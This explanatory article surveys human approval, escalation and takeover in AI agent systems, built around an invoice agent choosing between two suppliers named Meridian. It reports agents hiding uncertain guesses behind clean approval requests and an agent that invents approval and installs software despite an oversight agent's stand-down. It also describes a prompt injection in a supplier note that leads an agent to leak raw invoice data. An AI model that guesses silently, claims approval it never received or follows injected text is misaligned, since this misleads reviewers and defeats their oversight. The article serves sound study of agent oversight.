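# Human approval, escalation and takeover in AI agent systems

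## What happens when an AI agent stops for a person?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in several steps by calling tools. Some tools only fetch information. Others have side effects, which are changes outside the agent, such as a sent email, an overwritten file or a payment. Most agent products therefore stop at certain points so that a person can approve a step, answer a question or take over the work. All of this is usually called "human in the loop", which covers quite different requests, such as asking a clerk to approve a payment or to explain which supplier it is for.

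Suppose an AI agent that pays a company's bills has a €48,000 invoice from "Meridian Ltd". The company's supplier list has two records under that name, with different bank accounts. The agent is 70% sure which record the invoice belongs to, picks that one, and asks the clerk on duty, "Pay Meridian Ltd €48,000?"

### The agent's loop and where it can stop

Agents with very different purposes run on the same simple loop. Bolin (2026) describes it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The software sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, instructions and a list of tools. If the model requests a tool call, the software runs it, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model instead returns a message for the user, which may be an answer or a follow-up question. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes broadly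 the same loop in two other agents, Claude Code and OpenClaw.

The software around the model, called the harness, runs the tool calls, keeps the agent's state and enforces permissions. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) treats a practical agent as a model operating inside a harness. This separation matters for oversight because the model changes nothing on its own. When the model emits text requesting a payment, for example, the harness makes the payment and can wait before doing so.

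In the Meridian case, the loop might run twice before the model requests anything risky. The model requests the text of the invoice, and the harness returns it. The model then requests all suppliers named "Meridian Ltd", and the harness returns two records. Next, the model requests a payment of €48,000 to the supplier in one of those records, and the harness holds the call.

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* gives a typical sequence for holding a call:

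1. The run records an interruption instead of executing the tool.
2. The application receives the pending item, along with a state that it can store.
3. The application approves or rejects the item, usually on a person's decision.
4. The same run resumes from the stored state.

Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, lets an approval request stay pending indefinitely, or lets the process exit and resume later from the saved session. If the person refuses, the model receives a rejection message in place of the tool's result. According to Anthropic, the model then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

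In the enterprise design in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the harness waits for approval with the tool's name, its parameters and the "resolved entities" saved. These entities are the particular records that the system has matched to the names. Once the call is approved, the harness then runs exactly what it saved. This protects the clerk, because the agent cannot change the payee after the clerk approves the payment. It also means that the system has already chosen between the two Meridians when the request reaches the clerk.

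Some pauses happen only if the model requests them. In an example from Oracle's *Interrupts & human-in-the-loop*, the instructions tell a purchasing agent always to request human approval before it submits an order. If the model skips that step, the order tool does not stop the order. OpenAI's example marks the tool as needing approval, so the harness stops the call whether or not the model requests approval.

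### Five kinds of human involvement

The kinds differ in who starts them and in what the person then decides.

| Kind | Who starts it | What the person decides | In the Meridian case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | The harness, by rule | Whether a proposed action runs | "Pay Meridian Ltd €48,000?" |
| Clarification request | The agent | The missing information | "Two supplier records match this invoice. Which company sent it?" |
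| Escalation | The agent, a rule or a first reviewer | The matter itself, with more authority or knowledge | The invoice goes to the purchasing manager who placed the order |
| Interruption | The person | Whether the agent goes on, and with what instruction | The clerk sees the agent open the wrong record and stops it |
| Takeover | The person, or the agent by asking for it | Every step from then on | The clerk picks the record and enters the payment by hand |

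An approval gate and a clarification request can look alike within an agent system because both suspend the loop at the same place. In Anthropic's toolkit, a permission request and a clarifying question reach the application through the same function. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a framework for personal agents that also sends both through one channel, but it says that the agent's question seeks "clarification rather than authorization".

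But an approval releases a call that the agent has already composed, while an answer to a question enters the loop like a tool result, and the model composes its next call with that answer in its context. When two records could match a payment, a clerk who approves the call sends the money to the one the agent chose, and the approval request doesn't show that there was another. If the agent instead asks which record to use, the clerk can choose by answering "the Meridian in Cork".

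Anthropic's toolkit lets an application offer the reviewer more than "yes" and "no". The reviewer can change the inputs before the call runs, reject it with a reason, or suggest an alternative. A clerk who can change the inputs could correct the supplier record as part of the approval. To do this, the clerk has to see the record's number or bank account and know that another record exists.

Escalation concerns who decides. The clerk who set the agent to work may have the authority to release €48,000 but not know which Meridian delivered the goods. Zhou and colleagues list sensitive data, an irreversible operation, and confidence below a threshold as common triggers for an agent to halt and request human input. The request must also reach someone who can answer it. The design in *Agent-First Tool API* sends each approval request to an approver named in the tool's permission policy, so a single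 pause can be both an approval gate and an escalation.

A person can interrupt an agent without the agent having asked for anything. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, users can interrupt the loop at any point to cancel the work or change its direction. This is useful to someone who is watching, but the clerk in the Meridian case may well be doing something else.

Takeover involves the person most, because they carry out steps themselves instead of judging the agent's. An early example was Operator, an OpenAI agent for online tasks such as booking restaurants. *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (Axios, 2025) described how Operator switched into a "takeover mode" so that the user could enter login credentials or payment details. When the user has finished, control has to return to the agent, which is called handback.

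### What the agent can be unsure about

An agent may be unsure what the user wants, what the facts are, or whether an action will work. The survey *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025) similarly distinguishes between interpreting instructions, planning, and the outcomes of actions. The distinction matters in practice because a person can resolve only some of these doubts.

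Sometimes the agent is missing information about what the user wants. Suppose a manager types "pay Meridian" when the company owes money to two companies called Meridian. No database records which one the manager means. Only the manager can say, and needs little more than a list of the two debts to answer.

Which company sent the €48,000 invoice is a question of fact, so nobody's preference changes the answer. The agent may be able to answer it by comparing the tax number or bank account on the invoice with the two records. A clerk can answer it too, but needs to see the invoice and both records side by side. Authority to release payments does not help the clerk identify the company.

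The agent may not know **whether the action will work**. The bank may reject the transfer, or the connection may drop after the bank has received the order, leaving the agent unable to tell whether the money moved. The clerk can't settle this beforehand, but can accept the risk if the request shows the consequences of a failure and how to undo them. The agent learns the outcome by checking the payment's status afterwards.

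Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, tried to measure how often an uncertain agent should ask the user and how often it should look elsewhere. They took 19,022 uncertain steps from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated retail and airline customers. A language model labelled the steps and the researchers corrected the labels. Tools, policies or the interaction history could supply the missing information in 89.1% of the steps, and the other 10.9% depended on something only the user knew. The largest group, about a third of all steps, was "entity grounding", which means finding out which customer, booking or other record a request refers to. The Meridian problem is of this kind. The proportions depend heavily on the setting, since shops and airlines keep nearly everything relevant in databases. In an office where supplier details aren't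 written down, more of the missing information would have to come from people.

The same researchers give the distinction a mathematical form. Their system samples several interpretations of the user's goal (five, in the experiments) and estimates, for each one, a probability distribution over the agent's next action. Entropy, written H, measures how spread out a distribution is; it is zero when one action is certain. With p₁ to p_K for the K distributions and p̄ for their average, the total uncertainty splits into two parts:

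H(p̄) = [H(p̄) − average of H(pₖ)] + average of H(pₖ)

The part in square brackets measures how much the interpretations disagree about what to do. If it is high, the agent asks the user. The last term measures the doubt that remains once the goal is fixed. If that is high, the agent asks a verifier with read-only access to records. The system checks for disagreement first because which fact to look up may depend on what the user meant. If both values are low, the agent acts.

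In the invoice example, all five interpretations amount to "pay the company that sent this invoice", and under each one the agent is split 70 to 30 between the records. The interpretations agree, so the bracketed part is zero. The remaining uncertainty is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or about 0.61. This exceeds the verification threshold of 0.20 that the researchers set for one of their models, so the agent should check the records before asking anyone. For the manager who typed "pay Meridian", if three interpretations point firmly to one supplier and two to the other, the uncertainty is about 0.67 and comes entirely from the disagreement. This exceeds the threshold of 0.25 for asking, so the agent should ask. The thresholds vary by model, and a second model needed 0.20 for asking and 0.08 for checking.

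*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) describes a simpler scheme. At each step, the agent reports its confidence in the action and its uncertainty about whether the request is fully specified. If that uncertainty reaches a threshold, the agent asks for clarification instead of acting. This catches "find me a shirt" with no size or colour. The Meridian invoice would probably not trigger a question, because the request to pay it is complete and the 70% would be reported as action confidence, which the threshold does not cover.

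Neither scheme treats "Pay Meridian Ltd €48,000?" as a request for information. Li and colleagues class a confirmation that policy requires as part of acting, not clarifying. The clerk's "yes" grants permission, which a company may have good reasons to require even when the agent has nothing to clarify.

### Reversibility

A side effect is reversible to the extent that someone can restore the earlier state without too much effort, expense or disruption. Reversibility largely determines when a person needs to be involved. If an action is easy to undo, a person can review it after the agent has acted. Otherwise, review is useful only beforehand.

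*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) turns this into a three-level rule. Searches and calculations run without approval. Recoverable actions, such as modifying a file, also run immediately, but the user is notified and can undo them. Deleting data and sending money require explicit approval. The guide puts sending an email in the middle level, which seems too lenient because little can be undone once the recipient has read it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) adds impact as a criterion, meaning the damage if the action is wrong. Its harness first blocks actions that a rule forbids, then allows those that a rule marks as low-risk, and sends the rest to a person.

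The same task can include actions that are easy to undo and actions that are not. If the agent drafts the Meridian payment incorrectly, deleting the draft takes a few seconds. Once the bank has sent the money, recovering the €48,000 depends on other people, including the company that received it. Someone also has to notice the mistake before it can be undone. If the clerk believes the right Meridian has been paid, the first sign of trouble may be a reminder some weeks later from the Meridian that is still owed the money.

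### What products ship

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) provides the fullest count so far. It covers 59 academic papers, 21 production systems and 26 security plugins as of April 2026, relying on public documentation for the products. Sixteen of the 21 systems let people set boundaries in advance, such as which folders or networks the agent may touch. Fifteen have runtime approval, which pauses the agent for a person's decision, and fourteen let people write rules for its behaviour. (The paper at one point describes runtime approval as the most widely deployed of these, but boundaries are more common in its own count.) No product labelled data by how far the agent should trust it or automatically checked each action against the user's original request, though both ideas are popular with researchers.

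Products differ in what they ask a person to approve at runtime. Most ask about a single command or call, but Devin, a coding agent, asks for approval of a whole plan and later of the finished code changes. Codex runs commands freely inside a sandbox, a walled-off environment, and asks when a command would reach beyond it. Other systems ask about every action, actions they rate as high-risk, commands that match a list of dangerous patterns, or whatever the user's rules specify. Microsoft's agent framework also supports escalation when the agent's confidence falls below a threshold, which is the only trigger in the survey based on the agent's doubt. The others would stop the Meridian payment because it is a payment, even if there were only one Meridian.

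The survey covers security decisions, so it has no category for clarification requests and does not show how many products support them. Anthropic's agents, for example, have a tool for asking the user one to four multiple-choice questions at a time, each with two to four options. The tool is not available to subagents, the helper agents that do parts of a task for a main agent, so a subagent that found two Meridians could not use it to ask the user.

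Products also differ in what they show the person. Some show only "Allow this action?", many show the raw command, and a few add an explanation of the risk. Wang and colleagues found that the most informative displays, such as a line-by-line comparison of changes or an outline of the plan, appear when the person reviews file edits or whole plans. Approvals of single commands, which make up most of daily use, tend to show the least information.

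## How can an approval hide a question nobody answered?

A clerk who answers "yes" to "Pay Meridian Ltd €48,000?" has decided that their company may pay this bill. The approval doesn't establish which Meridian sent the bill, and the clerk may not know that this is in question.

### How the doubt disappears

In the Meridian case, this takes six steps:

1. The agent finds two supplier records that match the invoice and leans 70 to 30 towards one of them.
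2. The payment tool accepts exactly one supplier number. It has no field for a second candidate.
3. The agent enters the likelier number. This is a silent guess, because the agent tells nobody that there was a choice.
4. The harness builds the approval request from the finished call, so the request contains only the chosen supplier and the amount.
5. The clerk sees a familiar name and a plausible amount, and approves.
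6. The harness makes the payment and logs the clerk's name and decision.

Common developer tools work this way. In Anthropic's toolkit, the function that handles approvals receives the tool's name and its input. Sample code from Esri, a maker of mapping software, builds a request from the same two items and adds "Do you approve?" If the input includes the supplier number, a careful clerk could look it up, but would find a real supplier with the right name and nothing pointing to the other record.

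An approval can also hide a setting that the user never mentioned. In an example from *Just Do It!?* (2025), a user asked an agent to share notes with someone the user hardly knew. The user did not specify an access level, and the agent kept the default, "Full Access". An approval prompt such as "Share the notes?" would have hidden that choice.

Sometimes an agent only guesses that a person has approved an action. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes a real incident in which an agent had been recommending a piece of software to the head of a research project. The researcher said "continué", which in their conversations usually meant "keep talking". The agent replied "with your approval, I will proceed to install" and started at once, although a second agent with an oversight role had told it to stand down. In the log of this exchange, only the agent used the word "approval".

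The payment request also looks the same however unsure the agent was. Suppose that on Monday the agent is 51% confident that Meridian Ltd, rather than the other Meridian, sent the invoice. On Tuesday another invoice has a clearer address, and the agent is 99% confident. On both days the clerk reads "Pay Meridian Ltd €48,000?" If the agent's percentages are accurate, a clerk who approved a hundred invoices like Monday's would send about 49 payments, or €2.35 million, to the wrong company. With a hundred like Tuesday's, about one payment would go to the wrong company.

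### Confidence laundering

*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in handoffs between software components. Confidence laundering means turning an uncertain decision into a clean-looking output that the recipient trusts too much. A component passes on a commitment, such as a search query, a tool call or a completed field, because the next component needs something definite to work with, but it doesn't pass on the doubt behind that commitment. A complete, correctly formatted call can also look as if its content has been checked, when only its format is known to be valid.

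The paper puts the loss into simple mathematics. Let π be the agent's probabilities for the possible outputs, and let Φ be the step that selects one of them, usually the likeliest. The next component receives only y* = Φ(π). Very different values of π can produce the same y*. In the paper's example, an agent is choosing between three search queries. With probabilities of 95%, 3% and 2% it sends the first query, and with 36%, 34% and 30% it sends the same one. Any score g that the next component calculates from the query alone must therefore also be the same:

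Φ(π₁) = Φ(π₂), so g(Φ(π₁)) = g(Φ(π₂))

The next component can still check whether the query is sensible, but not how close the decision was. Shi and colleagues use the entropy of π to measure this loss. For the two Meridian invoices, the entropy is 0.69 on Monday, at 51/49, and 0.06 on Tuesday, at 99/1, so the payment call hides about twelve times as much uncertainty on Monday.

They then tested how well different handoffs preserve the doubt. Qwen-1.5B, a small language model, used web search to answer 600 questions from HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require several facts. It answered each question 20 times. The researchers grouped the answers by meaning and counted a question as uncertain if its answers were widely scattered. They tested whether a separate predictor could identify the uncertain questions from what the model passed on.

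| What the predictor received | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| The answer and an uncertainty score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| The answer and a written description of the doubt | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| The answer and data from the model's internal state | 0.874 | 89.3% |

AUROC is the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen uncertain question above a randomly chosen certain one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. About 79% of the questions were uncertain by the stricter of the paper's definitions. If the predictor faced the same mix, it could have scored 79% by always answering "uncertain", which is higher than the answer-only result and the same as the result for written descriptions.

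HotpotQA's difficulty ratings would not have helped identify the questions that left the model uncertain. It was uncertain on 78% of the easy questions, 82% of the medium ones and 77% of the hard ones. A clerk may have the same trouble with invoices, since an invoice that confuses the agent can look routine.

The table shows that a recipient could detect the doubt, but not whether it would act on it. A second experiment comes closer to testing that. Across several language models, the recipient was less overconfident when it received an uncertainty signal. However, the paper's text gives no effect sizes and doesn't explain how the researchers measured overconfidence, so the result is hard to weigh.

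### From software to a human approver

The mathematical argument also applies to people, because it depends only on what the message contains. A clerk who decides from the prompt alone has to treat Monday's and Tuesday's invoices the same way. But a clerk can open the supplier list, call the purchasing manager, or remember that only the Meridian in Cork delivered anything this month. The clerk is then using evidence that the agent didn't have.

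The experiments had no human reviewers, so it is a plausible inference, not a finding, that people trust clean-looking requests too much for the same reason software does. The experiments' ranking of handoffs also doesn't carry over directly to people, because a human reviewer can't read a model's internal state. Shi and colleagues recommend adding a readable summary when a person has to inspect the decision.

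*Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on how signals of doubt travel within a model, between software components, and on to people and organisations. The last stage is the least studied. The survey cites evidence that doubts expressed in ordinary language can make users rely less on wrong answers and check more. But later oversight can't restore a signal that was lost between two software components. If the harness never saved the second Meridian record as a candidate, an auditor who reads the log a year later will find only the clerk's approval.

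A human approval also adds authority, which may make the problem worse. Xia and colleagues use "object drift" for cases where uncertainty about one thing is later read as uncertainty about another. An approval could be misread in a similar way. The clerk meant "we may pay this bill", but the accounts department may later read the log entry as "a person confirmed the payee". *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than company policy says. Any claim about the agent's reliability then has to account for who really made the decisions.

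### When approval does settle the question

Resolving doubts is often the purpose of human approval. If the clerk knows which Meridian delivered the goods, looks at both records and approves, the company has a better answer than the agent could give. For this to work, the clerk must have the missing information, see that there was a choice, and have time to judge.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the reviewer **lacks the information** needed to judge a request. A user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Malicious text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called "report.csv", and the agent asks to send it to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved, and the file name is harmless. To spot the violation, the reviewer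 would have to know how the agent made the file several steps earlier. In an experiment with 80 people, those who saw only a short description approved 55% of the requests that broke the user's rules. With the exact arguments, the rules and a full log, the figure was 32.5%. The experiment tested rule violations rather than ambiguous instructions, but a clerk who has never dealt with either Meridian also lacks the facts needed to judge a request.

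In other cases the reviewer could easily supply the answer but **doesn't see the choice**. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked twelve employees of a technology company to use an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six runs the agent couldn't find the child price, so it estimated one, and only three of the six participants noticed. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, where residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed, one because the agent mentioned it and the other by happening to look at the right moment.

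The residency assumption seems to have come from the website's layout. The aquarium's site has a box that residents must tick, and the agent left it empty. For a children's museum that lists all its prices on one page, the same agent consistently assumed the user was a resident. A question about where the family lived would have taken seconds to answer.

Finally, the reviewer may not **take the time to judge**. The participants in that study were supervising three tasks at once. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the official website, said this rather defeated the purpose, and decided to trust it anyway. Proper checking takes time. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16.3 seconds with the short description and 38.6 seconds with the full log. At those speeds, a clerk with a hundred requests a day would spend about 27 minutes reviewing the short descriptions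 or more than an hour reviewing the full logs.

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents and found that four relied on frequent approval prompts at least some of the time. They also cite earlier research showing that people tend to grant too many permissions when prompts overwhelm them.

### Why one confidence number is only a partial remedy

The harness could add "70% sure" to the payment request. This would let the clerk spend more time on Monday's invoice than on Tuesday's. But the number doesn't show what the agent is unsure about. It might be the supplier, the amount, or whether the company has already paid the bill, and each of these calls for a different check.

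In their survey, Xia and colleagues suggest describing a signal of doubt by five things: the signal itself, what it is about, what it will be used for, where it is available, and whose doubt it expresses and who acts on it. "70%" is only the signal. Without the rest, a company might start using a score designed to select payments for spot checks to release payments automatically, which Xia and colleagues call "role mismatch". They also note that single numbers pass easily from one component to the next but carry little information, while richer descriptions often don't fit the formats that components accept.

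The confidence figure may also be wrong. *Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation* (Zhang, Yue and He, 2026) describes a model trained on adult heart scans that reports 95% confidence in a child's diagnosis. Confidence is also hard to combine over several steps. If the agent is 70% sure of the supplier and 90% sure of the amount, the chance that both are right is 63% only if the two errors are independent, and a badly scanned invoice could cause both.

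Another option is to act on the agent's uncertainty before it commits to a call. Xia and colleagues describe an "assistance gate", where the system's uncertainty determines whether it may continue alone or must first get help. It can need help because several next actions are plausible, or because the action is clear but one of its inputs isn't. In the Meridian payment, the unclear input is the payee, so the gate would produce a clarification request instead of an approval prompt.

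A human approver can resolve an agent's doubt only if the agent raises it. According to research cited in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), models often recognise an ambiguity when someone asks them about it, but otherwise answer as if there were none. The harness can also affect how often a model asks. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), the same model asked the user a question in 31.8% of runs with one harness and 10.5% with another.

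### Showing the rejected option

The request could also state the assumption and the alternative:

> Two suppliers are called Meridian Ltd, and the invoice has no tax number. I chose the one in Cork because it sent an invoice last month. The other is in Leeds. Which one should I pay?

The clerk now knows that there is a choice, why the agent leans one way, and what evidence is missing.

The evidence that this helps is mixed. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three ways of summarising an agent's finished work. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 65% of the time with a list of requirements and assumptions, compared with 39% with a flowchart of the agent's steps. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between designs. The researchers then built the list into a fuller interface and tested it with twelve new participants. Accuracy was 77.1% with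 the new interface and 72.9% with the ordinary display, which was not a meaningful difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it with the new interface, at 4.82 on a seven-point scale, than with the ordinary display, at 3.64.

A list of assumptions can itself become a clean-looking output. One participant reasoned that the steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense, and concluded that the result was right. The assumptions may not have caused this, since the new interface also highlighted evidence and put green check marks beside completed requirements. A question about two suppliers may work better because it is much quicker to check than a page of assumptions. The researchers wrote these lists by hand, and an agent that writes its own could leave out the assumption that matters.

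Hossain and colleagues tried showing reviewers the combined consequence of an action, with links to the supporting evidence. Reviewers approved somewhat fewer forbidden actions than with a log containing the same facts, but the difference could be due to chance. Their system also classes an action as allowed, forbidden or unknown, so missing evidence does not count as a sign of safety. This would be useful in the Meridian case, where the invoice had no tax number. The payee would be "unknown" even though the payment call was complete.

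### Keeping a record of open questions

A better prompt still relies on the agent to raise the doubt. The harness could instead save each doubt as a separate item and hold the action until somebody deals with it. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) tests agents that turn engineers' instructions into designs for structures. Its agent labelled some items as assumptions but did not ask about them, even when allowed to. The paper therefore proposes a similar approach, tracking unanswered assumptions in the system's state. It has not tested a rule that every assumption affecting the design must be resolved before release. Such a rule could be tiresome, since the agent, when free to ask, asked the user 45 questions on tasks whose instructions were already complete.

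Zhang and colleagues have a more detailed design, in which a registry keeps every uncertainty the system detects. Each entry is in one of six states.

| State | What it means | In the Meridian case |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | The system has noticed a doubt | Two supplier records match |
| Characterized | The system has recorded its type, evidence and risk | The payee is unclear, and €48,000 would be hard to recover |
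| Mitigated | The system is trying to reduce or limit the doubt | The agent compares bank accounts and tax numbers |
| Escalated | Someone with more authority must decide | The purchasing manager receives both records |
| Resolved | Evidence has reduced the doubt and risk enough | The manager finds a delivery note from the Cork company |
| Expired | Someone has decided despite the doubt and accepted the risk on record | The finance director pays the likelier company to avoid a late fee |

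When the system involves a person, it has to show the open doubts, the evidence on each side, its assumptions and the possible consequences. Each entry also links to the other doubts and decisions it affects. If the company later learns that it chose the wrong Meridian, it can use these links to find other payments that relied on the same match.

An ordinary approval log looks the same whether the clerk knew the answer, knowingly took a risk, or never heard about the second supplier. The registry shows the difference, but it has a possible loophole. Zhang and colleagues count human judgement as evidence, and a person may close an entry based on their expertise. If the harness treats every "yes" as such a judgement, the clerk could close a question without seeing it. To prevent this, the harness would have to accept only an answer to "Which Meridian sent this invoice?" or an explicit decision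 to pay without knowing.

The design comes with examples from a heart-ultrasound system but no measurements of whether reviewers make better decisions with it. It also can't help with doubts the system never detects. If the second supplier were listed as "Meridian Limited" and the agent searched only for "Meridian Ltd", it would find one record and have nothing to enter in the registry.

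## How often do people catch a wrong action before approving it?

Human approval protects a company only if the reviewer would reject a wrong request. The catch rate is the share of wrong requests that a reviewer rejects or corrects. Ordinary records rarely show it, because nobody has a list of the wrong requests. Clerks who approve 97 of 100 payments may have stopped exactly the three wrong ones, or they may have stopped three good ones and let every wrong one through. Measuring the catch rate requires an experiment in which researchers know which requests are wrong.

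### One dangerous command among routine ones

The largest such experiment appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and answered permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

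They rejected the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Anthropic compared this with auto mode, a feature of Claude Code in which an automated check reviews actions in place of the user. The check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the check stopped 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers stopped 6 that the check allowed. The other two numbers follow by subtraction:

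| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

If every command had needed approval from both the testers and the automated check, 943 (89.6%) would have been stopped. For this kind of danger, that is about half a percentage point more than with the automated check alone.

The testers' catch rate also fell from about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. But fatigue within the session can't explain most of the misses, since testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

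Part of the decline may also come from differences between testers rather than fatigue. Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to show the swapped prompt, so the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked quickly from the start.

The trial also doesn't report how many harmless commands the automated check would have blocked. It only reports what the check did with dangerous ones, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100% on those.

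### Why people stop checking reliable systems

Researchers expected results like these long before AI agents existed. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about the "ironies of automation". *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises her argument that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while reducing the experience they need when the automation fails. That loss of skill matters most when someone has to take over the task.

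Raja Parasuraman and colleagues later studied automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less closely because it has been reliable. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research showing that people watch automation less closely when they have other tasks, and that they pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. Both effects apply to a clerk who approves an agent's payments between phone calls.

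Complacency is partly a sensible response to experience. Suppose an agent picks the right supplier 99 times in 100, and a proper check takes two minutes. A clerk would spend more than three hours to find one wrong payment, and each check that finds nothing gives the clerk a reason to skip the next. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed twelve regular users of AI before their main experiment, and one said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others said they deliberately checked less when the stakes were low or time was short. But several didn't notice they had stopped checking until something went visibly wrong, such as the AI citing an article that didn't exist.

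As an agent improves, the person approving its actions sees fewer mistakes and so has less reason to look for the ones that remain.

### What happens in everyday use

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Neither figure measures how often users catch wrong actions, because most commands are probably harmless and a user who rejects a plan may just want something different. Still, the contrast suggests that people don't approve everything by reflex. A plan is written in ordinary language and concerns choices the user has opinions about, while a prompt often shows one technical command out of dozens.

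Reviewing the plan can miss a wrong action, because an agent can depart from its plan or meet a problem that the plan didn't anticipate. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the same large technology company as the researchers. The developers put real effort into drafting plans with their agents but rarely watched the agents at work. When they reviewed the results, they tended to treat the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done. In the Meridian case, "Match the invoice to a supplier, check the amount, pay" would be a good plan, but the agent would write it before discovering that there were two Meridians.

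Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (text instructions to the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may only reflect fatigue. But fewer approvals don't always mean less oversight. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than others, but also interrupted the agent more often.

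Anthropic also tried to compare the harm that gets through with manual approval and with auto mode. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was, with 7 corresponding to something like deleting rows from a live database, and from 0 to 10 on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

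This is weaker evidence than the trial because users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may work on different projects or be more experienced. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they depend on what gets flagged. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions but 3% of auto-mode sessions. Serious harm would then occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions (6.3% of 1%) and 0.072% of all auto-mode sessions (2.4% of 3%), and the ranking would reverse. Anthropic doesn't give the real flagging rates.

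### How far the 13.6% applies to other approvals

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, and published the trial when it announced that auto mode would become the default for most of its subscribers. The design is still informative, because each tester either approved the dangerous command or didn't. It is less clear whether a clerk handling a real payment would behave like a paid tester.

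Some features of the trial probably made the testers less careful than people are at work. They weren't working in their own codebases, so a destructive command threatened nothing they cared about, and some may have assumed a test environment was safe to damage. But they also knew someone was evaluating them, and the command was clearly dangerous to anyone who read it, which should have made them more careful. The payment request for Meridian has no obvious warning sign, so a reviewer who misses a clearly dangerous command has little chance of noticing a supplier number that is wrong but looks normal.

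The automated check's 89% catch rate was also measured on obviously dangerous commands. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, agreed that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but noted that it would still have let 11% of the commands through. Anthropic itself recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure, which only makes sense if they review more carefully than the testers did.

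When the problem is that the user never said what was allowed, automated checks do much worse. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the checks in three coding agents. In one task, a user asks for old experiment files to be deleted but doesn't say whose. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the check approves. On tasks like this, the checks stopped few of the actions that went beyond what the user was supposed to have authorised, and also blocked many legitimate ones:

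| Agent | Out-of-scope actions stopped | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 11 of 24 (46%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 6 of 84 (7%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 7 of 35 (20%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

None of the three checks blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than permitted ones. The main reason was missing information. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule the agent broke appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the tools had returned. When the researchers added the missing rule to the request, the checks missed 8% to 26% of the out-of-scope actions, compared with 67% to 92% in a repeat test without it. A stronger model didn't reliably help. The Meridian payment has the same problem, because a check can't detect a wrong payee without access to information that identifies the right one.

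People can do considerably better than 13.6% in other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided whether to approve each action blocked 59.6% of these.

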